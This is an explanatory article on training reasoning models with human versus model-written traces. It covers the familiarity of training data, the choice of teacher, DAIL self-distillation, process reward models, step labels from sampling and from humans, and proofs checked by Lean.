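On MATH, the Gemma and Llama students scored 17% and 19% without training, when the prompt contained four worked examples. They scored no higher after training on 7,500 human-written solutions.

The researchers read ten of the wrong-answer traces and found only minor errors in six, so a student model could still learn sound steps from such traces. Correctness mattered most on Countdown, where one bad step ruins the answer. On that task, training on right-answer traces led to about twice the accuracy of training on wrong-answer traces.

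Qwen2.5-1.5B was an exception on MATH. It solved 53% of the problems before training, 56% after training on human traces, and 52% or 53% after training on the Gemma teacher's traces. Chandra and colleagues suggest that the model had little left to gain on this kind of problem. The teacher may also have been a poor match because it came from a different family of models.

In a more direct test of familiarity, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma reworded the human MATH solutions while keeping the same logical steps. Training on the reworded solutions instead of the originals raised accuracy from 17% to 20% for Gemma-2-2B and from 30% to 37% for Gemma-2-9B. The larger student also did better with the reworded solutions than with the teacher's own correct traces, which gave 34%.

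The reworded solutions clearly helped, but familiarity may not be the reason. Their perplexity fell only from 3.996 to 3.873, a small change beside a gain of seven percentage points. The rewording also changed other things. In the published example, the reworded solution states the formula for the area of a circle, which the human solution used without stating, and ends with a standard "Final Answer" line. Filled gaps and a consistent format could each explain part of the gain.

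### Familiar nonsense

The most informative experiment in *Shape of Thought* kept familiarity nearly constant and made the reasoning worse. The same Gemma teacher wrote deliberately absurd solutions. In one problem, 24 lemons make 32 gallons of lemonade, and the task is to find how many lemons make 4 gallons. The absurd solution multiplies by the square root of 24, divides by the cube root of 4, and arrives at 9.26 lemons instead of 3. The researchers mixed such solutions with ones that reached the right answer, in different proportions, and trained Gemma-2-2B on each mixture. The loss at the start of training is another measure of familiarity, and again lower means more familiar.

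| Training traces | Starting loss | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.86 | 17% |
| Synthetic, right answers | 0.57 | 23% |
| Synthetic, wrong answers | 0.58 | 19% |
| 25% absurd | 0.55 | 18% |
| 50% absurd | 0.59 | 14% |
| 75% absurd | 0.58 | 12% |
| 100% absurd | 0.59 | 8% |

All the synthetic sets were about equally familiar to the student, yet its accuracy ranged from 23% down to 8%, so familiarity cannot explain any of that difference. The human traces were by far the least familiar but still beat every mixture that was at least half nonsense. Familiar text can therefore probably make up for a moderate number of errors, but not for reasoning that is mostly wrong.

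These experiments have several limits. The students were small base models, with at most 9 billion parameters, and larger models may depend less on familiar wording. There were only 594 traces of each kind for GSM8K and 354 for MBPP. Scoring used only final answers, or tests for code, so a student could get credit for bad reasoning.

The accuracies in the table are also each student's best at any point in training. Averaged over all of training, Llama-3.1-8B scored 15% on MATH with wrong-answer traces and 17% with human ones, which reverses their order in the table. The result for Gemma-2-2B is more reliable. Its scores varied by less than a point over five repetitions, and averaged 16.2% with human traces, 18.3% with wrong-answer traces and 22.3% with right-answer traces.

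### Long human solutions

The human solutions in GSM8K and MATH are short and tidy, so perhaps people simply need to write more. Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025), in *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, a study led from NVIDIA, tried this. They recruited former competitors in mathematics contests, who were by then students, professors and engineers, to solve 50 hard problems and document their thinking in great detail. The solutions went through four versions:

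1. The volunteers wrote long solutions, with instructions not to imitate the style of reasoning models.
2. They added labelled phases, such as "But wait..." for an obstacle and "Let's try another approach".
3. They added a section that tried simple special cases before the general problem.
4. They put the steps in the order in which someone might discover them, because the earlier versions often stated a conclusion before the reasons for it.

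For comparison, QwQ-32B-Preview, an Alibaba reasoning model, solved the same 50 problems. The student was Qwen2.5-32B, an Alibaba base model. The test had 256 recent competition problems, and the student attempted each one 64 times. In the table, "accuracy" is the share of all attempts that were correct, and "majority vote" is the share of problems where the student's most common answer was correct.

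| Training data | Examples | Average tokens | Accuracy | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ's traces | 50 | 3,444 | 19.3% | 33.6% |
| Human, version 1 | 50 | 2,679 | 5.5% | 15.2% |
| Human, version 2 | 50 | 2,840 | 5.0% | 13.3% |
| Human, version 3 | 50 | 3,088 | 3.9% | 10.9% |
| Human, version 4 | 50 | 3,171 | 4.5% | 13.3% |
| Version 4, edited by a model with instructions | 50 | 2,591 | 7.8% | 18.0% |
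| Version 4, edited by a model with instructions and examples | 50 | 1,367 | 10.0% | 15.6% |

Training on just 20 of QwQ's traces raised the student's accuracy to 17.1%, above the 11.7% of a much larger Qwen model that specialised in mathematics but did not reason at length. Training on the human solutions seems to have left accuracy roughly unchanged. With the 20 QwQ traces in its prompt instead of training, the student scored 5.4%, or 13.3% by majority vote.

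The volunteers' revisions did not help, and version 1 remained the best of the four. Editing by a language model helped, about doubling accuracy in the better case, even though it made the solutions much shorter. Du and colleagues think that the volunteers' differing styles made it hard for the student to learn a stable pattern from so few examples, and that the model's editing made the solutions more uniform. This may well be part of the reason, but uniformity is not enough, because accuracy stayed at about 12% when they trained the student on thousands of solutions by an ordinary Qwen model, all in much the same style.

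Several other explanations fail as well:

- **Length.** QwQ traces averaging 2,421 tokens, shorter than any of the human versions, still gave 19.7%. Traces averaging about 6,000 tokens gave 23.3%, so length helps a little among QwQ's own traces but cannot explain the gap.
- **Reflective phrases.** Removing QwQ's ten most common ones, such as "but wait", lowered accuracy only to 18.7%. Adding them to the human solutions had not helped.
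- **Correct answers.** QwQ traces with wrong final answers gave 21.2%, slightly more than the right ones.

The remaining explanation is either something about how one step leads to the next in QwQ's traces or the fact that teacher and student come from the same family of models. The study cannot separate the two. It also doesn't test think-aloud transcripts, which might do better or worse than the four versions of the solutions that volunteers wrote and then revised.

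### Choosing a teacher

It would be natural to choose the strongest available model as the teacher. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2026), in *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models*, tested this assumption as part of OpenThoughts, a project that builds open datasets for training reasoning models. They gave the same questions to three teachers, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31,600 examples from each, and measured its average accuracy on mathematics, code and science benchmarks. These are the results when the training questions were about code:

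| Teacher | Overall | Code | Mathematics | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 44.2% | 29.5% | 58.7% | 44.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42.3% | 27.2% | 54.7% | 46.5% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 29.0% | 0.5% | 52.1% | 37.2% |

QwQ-32B was the best teacher overall, although DeepSeek-R1 is the stronger model. For example, R1 beats QwQ by 23 percentage points on a benchmark built from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The student and QwQ are both Qwen models, which fits the familiarity explanation, but the experiment did not vary familiarity separately from the teacher's other qualities.

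A mismatch can badly hurt a student's performance, as happened when one learned from Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a Microsoft model. The student averaged about 17% on the same three code benchmarks before it trained on Phi's solutions to code questions, and almost nothing afterwards, though it did reasonably well in mathematics. The likelier cause is that it copied something about the form of Phi's answers that made its code unusable in the tests, not that it forgot how to program.

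The student's size matters too. When Du and colleagues trained 7-billion and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 on the same QwQ traces, the models scored no better than the baseline, and sometimes worse. But a small student can do well with far more data. Guha and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 1.2 million examples, and it reached 53% on AIME 2025. Fifty examples may be enough only for a model that already has most of the needed ability.

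Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From* that a dataset's usefulness depends on both the model that wrote it and the model that learns from it. They had several models generate text without a prompt, then trained the very small Qwen2.5-0.5B on it. This student model gained most from its own text. Text from Qwen2.5-7B, which is of the same generation, came second, ahead of text from the newer and more capable Qwen3-8B. Text from a small Llama model helped least and often made the student worse.

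Their next measurement goes against familiarity as an explanation, although this pattern seems to support it. At one setting, average probability did not predict which text would help. The student assigned almost the same probability to its own text and the Llama text, with average losses of 9.10 and 9.01 per token, but only its own text improved its reasoning.

This finding is a problem for perplexity as a general guide, though perhaps a smaller one for reasoning data. A loss of 9 per token corresponds to a perplexity above 8,000, whereas the solutions that Ren and colleagues compared in their rewording test had average perplexities between about 2 and 11. Text that improbable is close to random and contains no questions or deliberate solutions. The finding shows that two texts with the same average loss can differ in ways that matter to a student model, but not that perplexity is useless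 for comparing two readable solutions to the same problem.

Before generating a large dataset, a developer is safer trying several teachers on a small scale than choosing one by its benchmark scores or the perplexity of its traces.

### Why the most familiar data may teach nothing new

The traces most familiar to a model are probably not the best ones for fine-tuning it, because it learns mostly from surprising tokens. Training raises a token's score in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already gave that token, so a trace with a perplexity of 1 would leave the model unchanged. Surprising tokens help most when they supply a step the model lacked, such as the unexplained "4", rather than an unfamiliar turn of phrase.

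A model can learn more or less from its own solutions than from human ones, depending on the task. Ren and colleagues trained Mistral on its own solutions, keeping only those with right answers. On algebra, it scored 25.7%, compared with 20.6% when trained on human solutions. On ECQA, it scored 58.6%, compared with 68.0% when trained on human rationales. The researchers read the ECQA solutions and found that many reached the right answer without sound reasoning. The human rationales had better content, although they were less familiar to the model.

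Alemohammad and colleagues similarly conclude that training a model on its own unprompted text mostly strengthens abilities it already has. Qwen2.5-0.5B improved at mathematics and code after this training, but a Llama student that went through the same procedure showed no gain in mathematics and got worse at code. A model that lacks a method entirely must get it from another source, which for the hardest problems may have to be a person.

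### Putting expert solutions into the student's own words

Mendes, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation*, treat expert solutions as valuable but hard to imitate. Experts can supply traces for problems that a model never solves, but they write for other people and skip steps that those readers can fill in. A student model trained directly on such text learns to skip the same steps without being able to fill them in.

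Their method is called Distribution Aligned Imitation Learning, or DAIL. It is a form of self-distillation, because the student and the teacher are copies of the same model. The teacher's only advantage is that it has the expert's solution in its prompt. The method has two stages, rewriting and training:

1. The researchers collect hard problems, each with an expert solution.
2. The teacher writes out a full solution as if it were solving the problem unaided, following the expert's route and filling in the missing steps.
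3. For reasoning models, teacher and student write the trace together. The student proposes each token, and the token stays if the teacher gives it at least a set probability. Otherwise the teacher chooses a token instead. This keeps the trace close to the student's normal way of working and stops it from mentioning the solution it is supposed not to have seen.
4. The researchers set up another copy of the model as a bad example. Its prompt contains only the key results from the expert's solution, with the reasoning between them removed.
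5. The student trains to match the teacher's token probabilities and to move away from those of the bad example.

The last two steps address a problem that the rewriting creates. A model that can see the answer may skip the reasoning needed to reach it. In the pencil problem, a teacher that knows the solution contains 28 and 7 could write "28 pencils remain, so each person gets 7" without ever counting the people. The trace would be fluent, familiar and correct, but a student trained on it would learn to jump to answers that it won't have in a test. The model writing the bad example is given only 36, 28 and 7, so it is especially likely to make such jumps, which training can then identify and discourage.

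The loss for a trace *r* combines the two aims:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{i} \Big[ D_{\text{KL}}\big(M_\theta \,\|\, M_{\text{T}}\big) - \gamma\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(M_\theta \,\|\, M_{\text{NR}}\big) \Big]$$

Here *M*θ is the student's probability distribution over the next token at position *i* of the trace, *M*T is the teacher's, and *M*NR is that of the bad example, which the paper calls the negative reference. The KL divergence, *D*KL, measures how far one distribution is from another. Reducing the first term brings the student closer to the teacher, and the minus sign rewards distance from the bad example. The weight γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much that distance counts.

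Mendes and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 417 past AIME problems, each of which it had failed 32 times in a row. The solutions came from a community wiki, so "expert" is a loose description. They then tested the model on newer, harder competition problems and measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is right. DAIL improved on the original model throughout, most clearly when *k* was large.

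The comparisons with other methods separate familiarity from content better than any of the earlier experiments:

| Training text | Familiar to the student? | Contains the expert's steps? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert solutions as written | No | Yes | Worse than no training |
| The model's own explanations of the known answer, as in STaR | Yes | No | Worse than no training |
| Expert solutions rewritten by the model, with DAIL's loss | Yes | Yes | Better than no training |

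Neither familiar wording nor expert content was enough alone. A stronger teacher cannot explain the improvement, because the teacher and student are the same model. However, only DAIL used the new loss, so the rows differ in loss as well as text. The loss matters, because with ordinary fine-tuning on the rewritten solutions, the model did very well on the training problems but generalised less well to new ones, as one would expect if it had learned to jump to known results.

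The team also trained two Qwen3 reasoning models on 669 olympiad proof problems, with solutions by Evan Chen, a coach of the US olympiad team. Reinforcement learning that relies on checkable answers cannot use such problems. After training with DAIL, the models reached about the same pass@128 on mathematics benchmarks as before while using half as many tokens. The researchers credit the directness of the expert solutions, which contain little of the repetition common in reasoning models' traces.

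The models improved mainly at solving problems when given many attempts. The largest gains, of up to 31%, were in pass@128, which counts a problem as solved if any of 128 attempts is correct. On the hardest benchmarks, the chance of success in a single attempt started at only about 5%. A user who asks once would notice much less improvement. On GPQA-Diamond, a graduate-level science test, Qwen2.5's single-attempt accuracy rose only from 34.1% to 35.1%. The pass@128 scores on that test, mostly above 90%, are weak evidence of reasoning, because 128 guesses at a multiple-choice question will almost certainly include the right answer.

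## How traces are checked for correctness

A trace has a correct answer if its last line matches the known result. It has correct steps if each one is true and follows from the problem and the steps before it. The steps of a valid proof must also together establish the whole claim. Suppose someone wants to prove that the sum of two odd numbers is always even, and writes 3 + 5 = 8, 7 + 9 = 16 and 11 + 1 = 12. Every step is correct, but they don't prove the claim for other odd numbers.

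### What a final-answer filter keeps

The cheapest check compares only the answers. Here are two invented attempts at the pencil problem, whose answer is 7.

| | Trace A | Trace B |
|---|---|---|
| Pencils in the boxes | 3 × 12 = 46 (wrong) | 3 × 12 = 36 |
| Pencils left after the gift | 46 − 8 = 28 (wrong) | 36 − 8 = 28 |
| People sharing | 4 | 4 |
| Pencils each | 28 ÷ 4 = 7 | 28 ÷ 4 = 6 (wrong) |
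| Final-answer filter | Keeps it | Discards it |

In trace A, the multiplication comes out ten too high and the subtraction ten too low, so the errors cancel. A model fine-tuned on this trace learns two incorrect calculations. Trace B is correct until its last line, but the filter discards the whole trace.

To find out how often right answers come with wrong steps, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, had twelve open-weight models solve problems from four datasets. People with doctoral-level training in mathematics then looked for the first wrong step in each solution. These are the results for solutions with the right final answer:

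| Problems | Solutions checked | Share with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 200 | 3.5% |
| MATH (high-school competitions) | 500 | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 500 | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad level) | 500 | 51.8% |

Current models would probably make fewer mistakes on these problems. The rise with difficulty is likely to persist, though, because when a model seldom solves a problem soundly, a larger share of its correct answers comes from luck. Developers tend to train on problems that are hard for their current model, and the filter is weakest on those problems.

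Even so, selecting for right answers improves the steps indirectly, since sound steps lead to right answers more often than unsound ones. In *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Kabra, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained small models by reinforcement learning on program-generated problems. Some questions were about invented people, such as the nephew of a birdwatcher's friend, so the model had to find the birdwatcher and the friend first. The reward depended only on the final answer, but the models' traces contained more correct intermediate answers as training went on. This is an average effect, so an individual trace that passes the filter may still be as bad as trace A. Such a trace won't necessarily ruin the training, since student models have improved even when trained on traces with wrong answers.

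The filter is useless for proofs. A proof problem states its conclusion in the question, so every attempt ends with the "right answer".

### People labelling each step

The obvious remedy is to have people check every step. OpenAI did this on a large scale for PRM800K, the dataset described in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023). It contains about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions, which a model based on GPT-4 wrote for 12,000 MATH problems.

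Labellers marked a step positive if it was correct, easy to verify and brought the solution closer. A step that was correct and easy to verify but made no progress was neutral, and everything else was negative. A correct step could therefore be negative if it was too hard to check. The labellers saw the correct final answer but no worked solution, because a worked solution might have biased them towards one route. To be hired, they had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 test questions.

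Labels on obvious mistakes are of little use, so in the main phase the team mostly chose solutions that its best automatic checker had rated highly but that reached a wrong answer. Labellers stopped at the first step they marked as negative. In a smaller simulation, choosing solutions this way made each label about as useful as 2.6 labels on randomly chosen solutions.

Lightman and colleagues used the labels to train a process reward model, which reads a solution and estimates the probability that each step is right. Multiplying the probabilities gives a score for the whole solution. Four steps at 0.95 each give 0.81, and changing one of them to 0.2 lowers the score to 0.17. They then generated many solutions to each test problem and picked the one with the highest score, which had the right answer for 78.2% of 500 MATH problems. On recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 attempts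 per question, this method scored 72.9%, compared with 61.3% for taking the most common answer and 63.8% for using an outcome reward model, which learns only from whether final answers are right.

The two reward models were trained on different solutions, so the comparison did not isolate the effect of step labels. The team repeated it on a small scale with identical solutions, and step labels still gave better results. In this repeat, the labels came from the large process reward model rather than from human labellers.

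Human step labels become less reliable as the problems get harder. Zheng and colleagues gave their expert labellers reference solutions because the experts hesitated so much over olympiad problems. Each solution went to three experts, and to as many as five if they disagreed. The team discarded about 30% of solutions because no three experts agreed, so the finished benchmark leans towards errors that experts can agree on. Among the solutions it kept, the first three experts had agreed on the error's location in only 47.8% of the Omni-MATH solutions that contained one, and had agreed that there was no error in 95.9% of the error-free GSM8K solutions.

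There is also no settled way to label the steps after an error. In trace A, 28 ÷ 4 = 7 is true, but the 28 came from two mistakes. Labeling in PRM800K stops at the first negative step, which mostly avoids the question. *BioPRM* (2026), which provides step labels for laboratory protocols in biology, labels each step separately, so an early error does not automatically make later steps wrong.

### Labels from sampled continuations

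A model can also produce step labels without judging any steps. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, proposed the standard method:

1. Take a solution to a problem with a known answer, and cut it off after the step to be labelled.
2. Have a model finish the solution several times from that point.
3. Count how many of the continuations reach the known answer.

Write *a*\* for the known answer and *a*₁, ..., *a*ₙ for the answers that the *N* continuations reach. The soft label is the share that are right:

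$$y^{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}(a_j = a^*)$$

The hard label is 1 if at least one continuation is right and 0 if none is.

Here is an example with eight continuations and invented counts. The last step comes from a different problem, which asks for the sum of the digits of 2¹⁰⁰.

| Step | Is it right? | Continuations with the right answer | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
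| "36 − 8 = 28 pencils are left." | Yes | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | Good |
| "Only the three friends share them." | No | 3 of 8 | 0.375 | Good |
| "2¹⁰⁰ = 1024¹⁰" | Yes | 0 of 8 | 0 | Bad |

The second step leaves out Maya. In five continuations the model divides 28 by 3, but in the other three it goes back to the question after finding a remainder and gets 7. The hard label is therefore "good", even though the step is wrong. The third step is true and useful, but the model must then work out a 31-digit number. It makes a mistake every time and never reaches the right answer, 115. Both labels therefore mark the step as bad, although the mistakes come after it.

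More continuations do not solve the problem. If the model has probability *p* of reaching the right answer from a step, the chance that the hard label is "good" is

$$1 - (1 - p)^N$$

Suppose a step is wrong and the model recovers from it one time in ten. The step then has a 34% chance of passing as good with four continuations and a 57% chance with eight. The soft label becomes more precise as *N* grows, but it measures the model's chance of success from that point, not whether the step is correct.

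Wang and colleagues labelled 160 GSM8K steps by hand and found that hard labels were right 86% of the time with four continuations and less often with more. They attributed the decline to wrong steps being labelled as good. A stronger model fails less often after right steps, but it also recovers from more wrong ones. Modern reasoning models probably make this second problem worse because they often correct themselves partway through.

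The method is attractive because it is cheap: the team labelled about 440,000 solutions without human annotators. In the team's own tests on MATH, a reward model trained on these labels chose better solutions than one trained on PRM800K. The team attributed this partly to having four times as much data, and partly to PRM800K's solutions coming from GPT-4, whose writing style differs from that of the open models in the test.

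### Sampled, model-judged and human labels compared

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, a study from Alibaba's Qwen team. They had Qwen models write several solutions to each of about 500,000 problems and labelled the steps by sampling eight continuations from each. They then had a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, judge every step of the same solutions. For human labels they used PRM800K. They trained a process reward model on each set of labels, starting from the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model each time.

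The reward models were tested in two ways. In best-of-8, the reward model picks one of eight solutions to each problem, and the score is the share of picks with the right final answer, averaged over seven benchmarks. On ProcessBench, the reward model has to find the first wrong step or report that there is none. The score is F1, here the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions and on sound ones, so a model that approves every solution scores zero.

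| Source of step labels | Solutions | Best-of-8 | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled, from Wang and colleagues | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 |
| Sampled, new | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Model-judged | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| Human (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

Human labels gave clearly better results on ProcessBench, with the least data. In best-of-8, the new sampled labels did slightly better, but no reward model matched the 66.2% scored by taking the most common of the eight answers.

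The rankings differ because best-of-8 scores only the final answer, so a reward model that correctly rejects trace A loses a point. On ProcessBench solutions with right answers and wrong steps, Zhang and colleagues report that the reward model trained on human labels found the error in 38.2% of cases on average, compared with 3.8% for the one trained on the 2023 sampled labels. Several publicly released reward models had largely come to check answers rather than steps, each giving more than 40% of solutions their lowest step score on the last step, where the answer usually is.

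The results by difficulty match both failures in the worked example. On GSM8K, the reward model trained on the new sampled labels had a higher F1 than the one trained on human labels (74.0 versus 68.2). On Omni-MATH, its F1 was lower (19.8 versus 44.3), and it found only 12.1% of the errors and wrongly flagged nearly half of the sound solutions. Sound steps in hard problems look bad because few continuations from them succeed.

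The comparison between sampled and model-judged labels is fair because both covered the same solutions. The human labels covered different solutions, which makes them harder to compare. PRM800K and ProcessBench also have much in common, including MATH problems, short solutions and a search for the first error, and this similarity may explain some of the human labels' advantage.

Zhang and colleagues got the best results by keeping a solution only if the two automatic methods, sampling and the model judge, agreed on where the first error was. This left about 40% of the data. A model trained on this subset did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all the model-judged labels. With a larger starting set, the same filter produced a 7-billion-parameter reward model that scored 73.5 on ProcessBench and 67.6% in best-of-8, above the majority vote. It also caught 53.9% of the errors in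 solutions that reached the right answer.

Plain sampling has continued to perform poorly for this purpose in later work. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) found very low ProcessBench scores for a reward model trained on automatically guessed step labels. The Qwen team's 2025 model still had the best overall score in that comparison. Sampling may suit other tasks better. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment* (2026) used it for reasoning about software tests, and people who checked 450 step labels corrected 46 (about 10%).

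The bigger change is that stronger models can now act as judges. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the judge in the 2025 study, scored 61.2 on ProcessBench when prompted to check solutions itself, while OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, scored 87.9. A developer who repeated the comparison today would get far better model-judged labels, which might well beat PRM800K's.

### Proofs that a program checks

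A process reward model is a learned judge, so it can be wrong or be fooled. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) contrasts such judges with checks that a program runs by fixed rules. In mathematics, the most thorough check of this kind is checking a formal proof.

Lean is a programming language and proof assistant in which people or models write definitions, statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check every step. Every proof has to pass the same check, so readers don't need to trust whoever or whatever wrote it. Lean comes with Mathlib, a large library of mathematics that has already been checked. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes how mathematicians now use AI models to verify their own papers in Lean.

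Lean can check formal proofs, which final-answer filters cannot do because a proof has no final answer to match. Each proof either passes or fails, and reinforcement learning can use that result as a reward without an answer key. Systems such as DeepSeek-Prover, Kimina-Prover and Seed-Prover are trained this way. Test sets such as miniF2F and PutnamBench supply formal statements, and Lean checks the proofs that models write for them.

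Most reasoning traces are in ordinary language, which Lean cannot check directly. For *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) therefore asked Claude models to prove theorems in numbered steps and to write each step in both English and Lean. The models got no feedback from Lean, so they could not correct their mistakes. Lean then checked the formal version of each step, and the result became the label for the English version. The first failing step and every step after it counted as wrong. This produced 152,005 labels on 10,634 proofs without human annotators.

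The team used either these labels or PRM800K to train Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, to check steps. The training method and number of updates were the same for both. The five tests use different measures, so scores can be compared only within a row.

| Test | Before training | PRM800K labels | Lean labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeanPRM-Bench | 48.2 | 60.3 | 74.7 |
| Hard2Verify | 37.1 | 63.1 | 72.8 |
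| PRMBench | 42.5 | 43.3 | 47.4 |
| IMO-GradingBench | 53.8 | 57.0 | 66.4 |
| ProcessBench | 74.3 | 83.0 | 74.9 |

Lean labels led to higher scores than human labels on four of the five tests. LeanPRM-Bench deserves less weight than the others because its proofs come from the same process as the Lean training data. On ProcessBench, human labels raised the score by nearly nine points, while Lean labels added almost nothing. A likely reason is that each dataset helps most with material like its own. The human-labelled set, PRM800K, consists of short solutions with final answers, while the Lean set consists of proofs. The team did not have a model judge label the same proofs, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from using Lean and how much from training on proofs.

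Lean is also much more reliable when it accepts a proof than when it rejects one. Claude Opus 5 reviewed 99 of the proofs without seeing their labels. It disputed 1 of the 52 labelled correct, but found no error in 20 of the 47 labelled wrong. Sampling also mislabels correct steps, but here a sound step can fail because the model wrote its Lean version badly, for example by applying a rule in the wrong direction. The team removed the kinds of failure where this was most common, but Opus 5 still judged 13 of 30 rejected steps sound in the two largest kinds that remained.

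Results from current frontier models give some reason to doubt the tests themselves. With prompting alone, three Claude models and GPT-5.6 Sol scored between 79.8 and 84.9 on ProcessBench, no higher than o1-mini in the Qwen team's test, though the prompts differed. Since models have become much better at mathematics since o1-mini, they may now fall short of a perfect score more because they disagree with the labels about what counts as an error than because they can't find errors. On LeanPRM-Bench, all four models disagreed with the labels on the same 26 of 200 proofs. The models may share a weakness, or some of those labels may be wrong.

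### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematical problems. Open problems have no answer key, and experts would need a very long time to read so many papers. The company withdrew three of the papers a day later. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper, and the other two relied on a construction that failed as a result. One wrong step in a long trace can likewise invalidate the results that depend on it.

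Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematicians' blog about Lean, reports that about 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code. None of the three withdrawn papers did. Lean catches mistakes like sign errors, since the next line would not follow.

Lean code attached to a paper does not always cover the paper's main result. Xena counts 290 theorems with Lean code in the release, and for about 38 of them the code does not state the main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had not said otherwise. Anyone collecting such papers as "verified" training data would have to check which part of each paper Lean had verified.

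Running the check can also require a lot of computing power. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem had 13 million lines, and the mathematician who examined it ran out of memory on his own computer. He needed a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

### What a proof checker cannot check

Lean guarantees that a proof establishes the formal statement. It cannot tell whether that statement is the one somebody had in mind. These two lines both concern the pencil problem, and "rfl" tells Lean to work out both sides and compare them:

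```
example : (3 * 12 - 8) / 4 = 7 := rfl
example : (3 * 12 - 8) / 3 = 9 := rfl
```

Lean accepts both lines. It rounds division of whole numbers down, so 28 / 3 is 9 and the second line is true. But that line is wrong for this problem because it leaves out Maya. A reader learns that four people are sharing from the English text of the problem, which no proof checker has access to.

Professional mathematicians can also misstate a theorem when they formalize it. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that says *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c* when *n* is at least 3. Though it looks right, this statement is false in Lean, where the natural numbers include 0, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Anyone trying to prove it would soon find the mistake, since a false statement can't be proved. A mistake that makes a theorem easier than intended is more dangerous, because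 the proof still succeeds and doesn't expose it.

An expert can usually compare a short formal statement with the original at a glance, but some statements rest on long chains of definitions. The formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom Math proved in Lean in October 2026, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. According to a post about the proof, its writer had not yet met anyone by November who claimed to have checked all of them carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are right, according to the post, is that the proof works, since wrong definitions would probably have made the theorem false. This is good evidence, but it is not the kind of certainty that Lean gives about the proof itself.

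Later work also builds on the definitions written for a proof. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) welcome AI's strength at formal proof but warn that rushing to formalise everything would probably do lasting damage.

Most reasoning has no formal version. *PRO-Step* (2026) studies models that answer questions by searching for information, and it uses the reasoning model QwQ-32B to label their steps. Its research team labelled 50 traces by hand and agreed with QwQ on 84% of steps. In a separate audit by stronger models, agreement was 0.82 for steps that gave an answer, 0.52 for searches and 0.12 for the reasoning in between, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The labels for reasoning steps recorded whether a step added useful new information, which capable judges can reasonably disagree about.

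One response is to narrow what counts as a good step. *VersaPRM* (2025), which extends step labels to many subjects beyond mathematics, has its model judge mark a step as bad if verifying it would take extensive effort. This rule makes labels more consistent but also penalises true steps that are hard to check, as PRM800K's instructions did.

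## Cost, access and variety of the two sources

Human-written and model-written reasoning data differ in cost, access and variety, which tables of benchmark scores don't show. Human-written data is expensive, and some of the data sold to dataset builders as human-written now comes from language models. Model-written data is very cheap, but the companies with the strongest models restrict access to their models' reasoning traces, and training on model output can narrow the range of methods that a student model learns.

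### What human work costs

AI developers buy much of their expert writing through companies such as Mercor, which says that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. The 凤凰网 feature *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026) follows a writer who joined Mercor after AI had taken over much of her previous field. The advertisement that led her there offered at least $45 an hour. She and several hundred others wrote questions that people might ask a chatbot, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of what made that answer ideal. Each task took several hours, and the work then went through further review. At $45 an hour, a three-hour task costs $135 in wages, not including the review.

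Short answers from ordinary people cost much less. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) paid $1.25 for a five-minute survey with a few open-ended questions, a rate of $15 an hour.

Experts disagree and some of their work is discarded, which raises the cost of each usable solution. ProcessBench used three or more experts per solution and discarded about 30% of solutions, so it needed at least 4.3 expert readings for every solution kept (3 ÷ 0.7). If each reading took ten minutes and experts cost $45 an hour, each usable solution would cost about $32.

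Human-written datasets are also small. Du and colleagues got solutions to 50 problems from their volunteers, and Xie and colleagues got at most 1,368 think-aloud transcripts. By contrast, NVIDIA's programming project had more than a million synthetic traces for one model.

### How much "human" data comes from models

People paid to write text may use a language model to do it. In 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues asked workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, to summarise texts. They estimated from keystroke records and the style of the summaries that 33–46% of the workers had used a language model.

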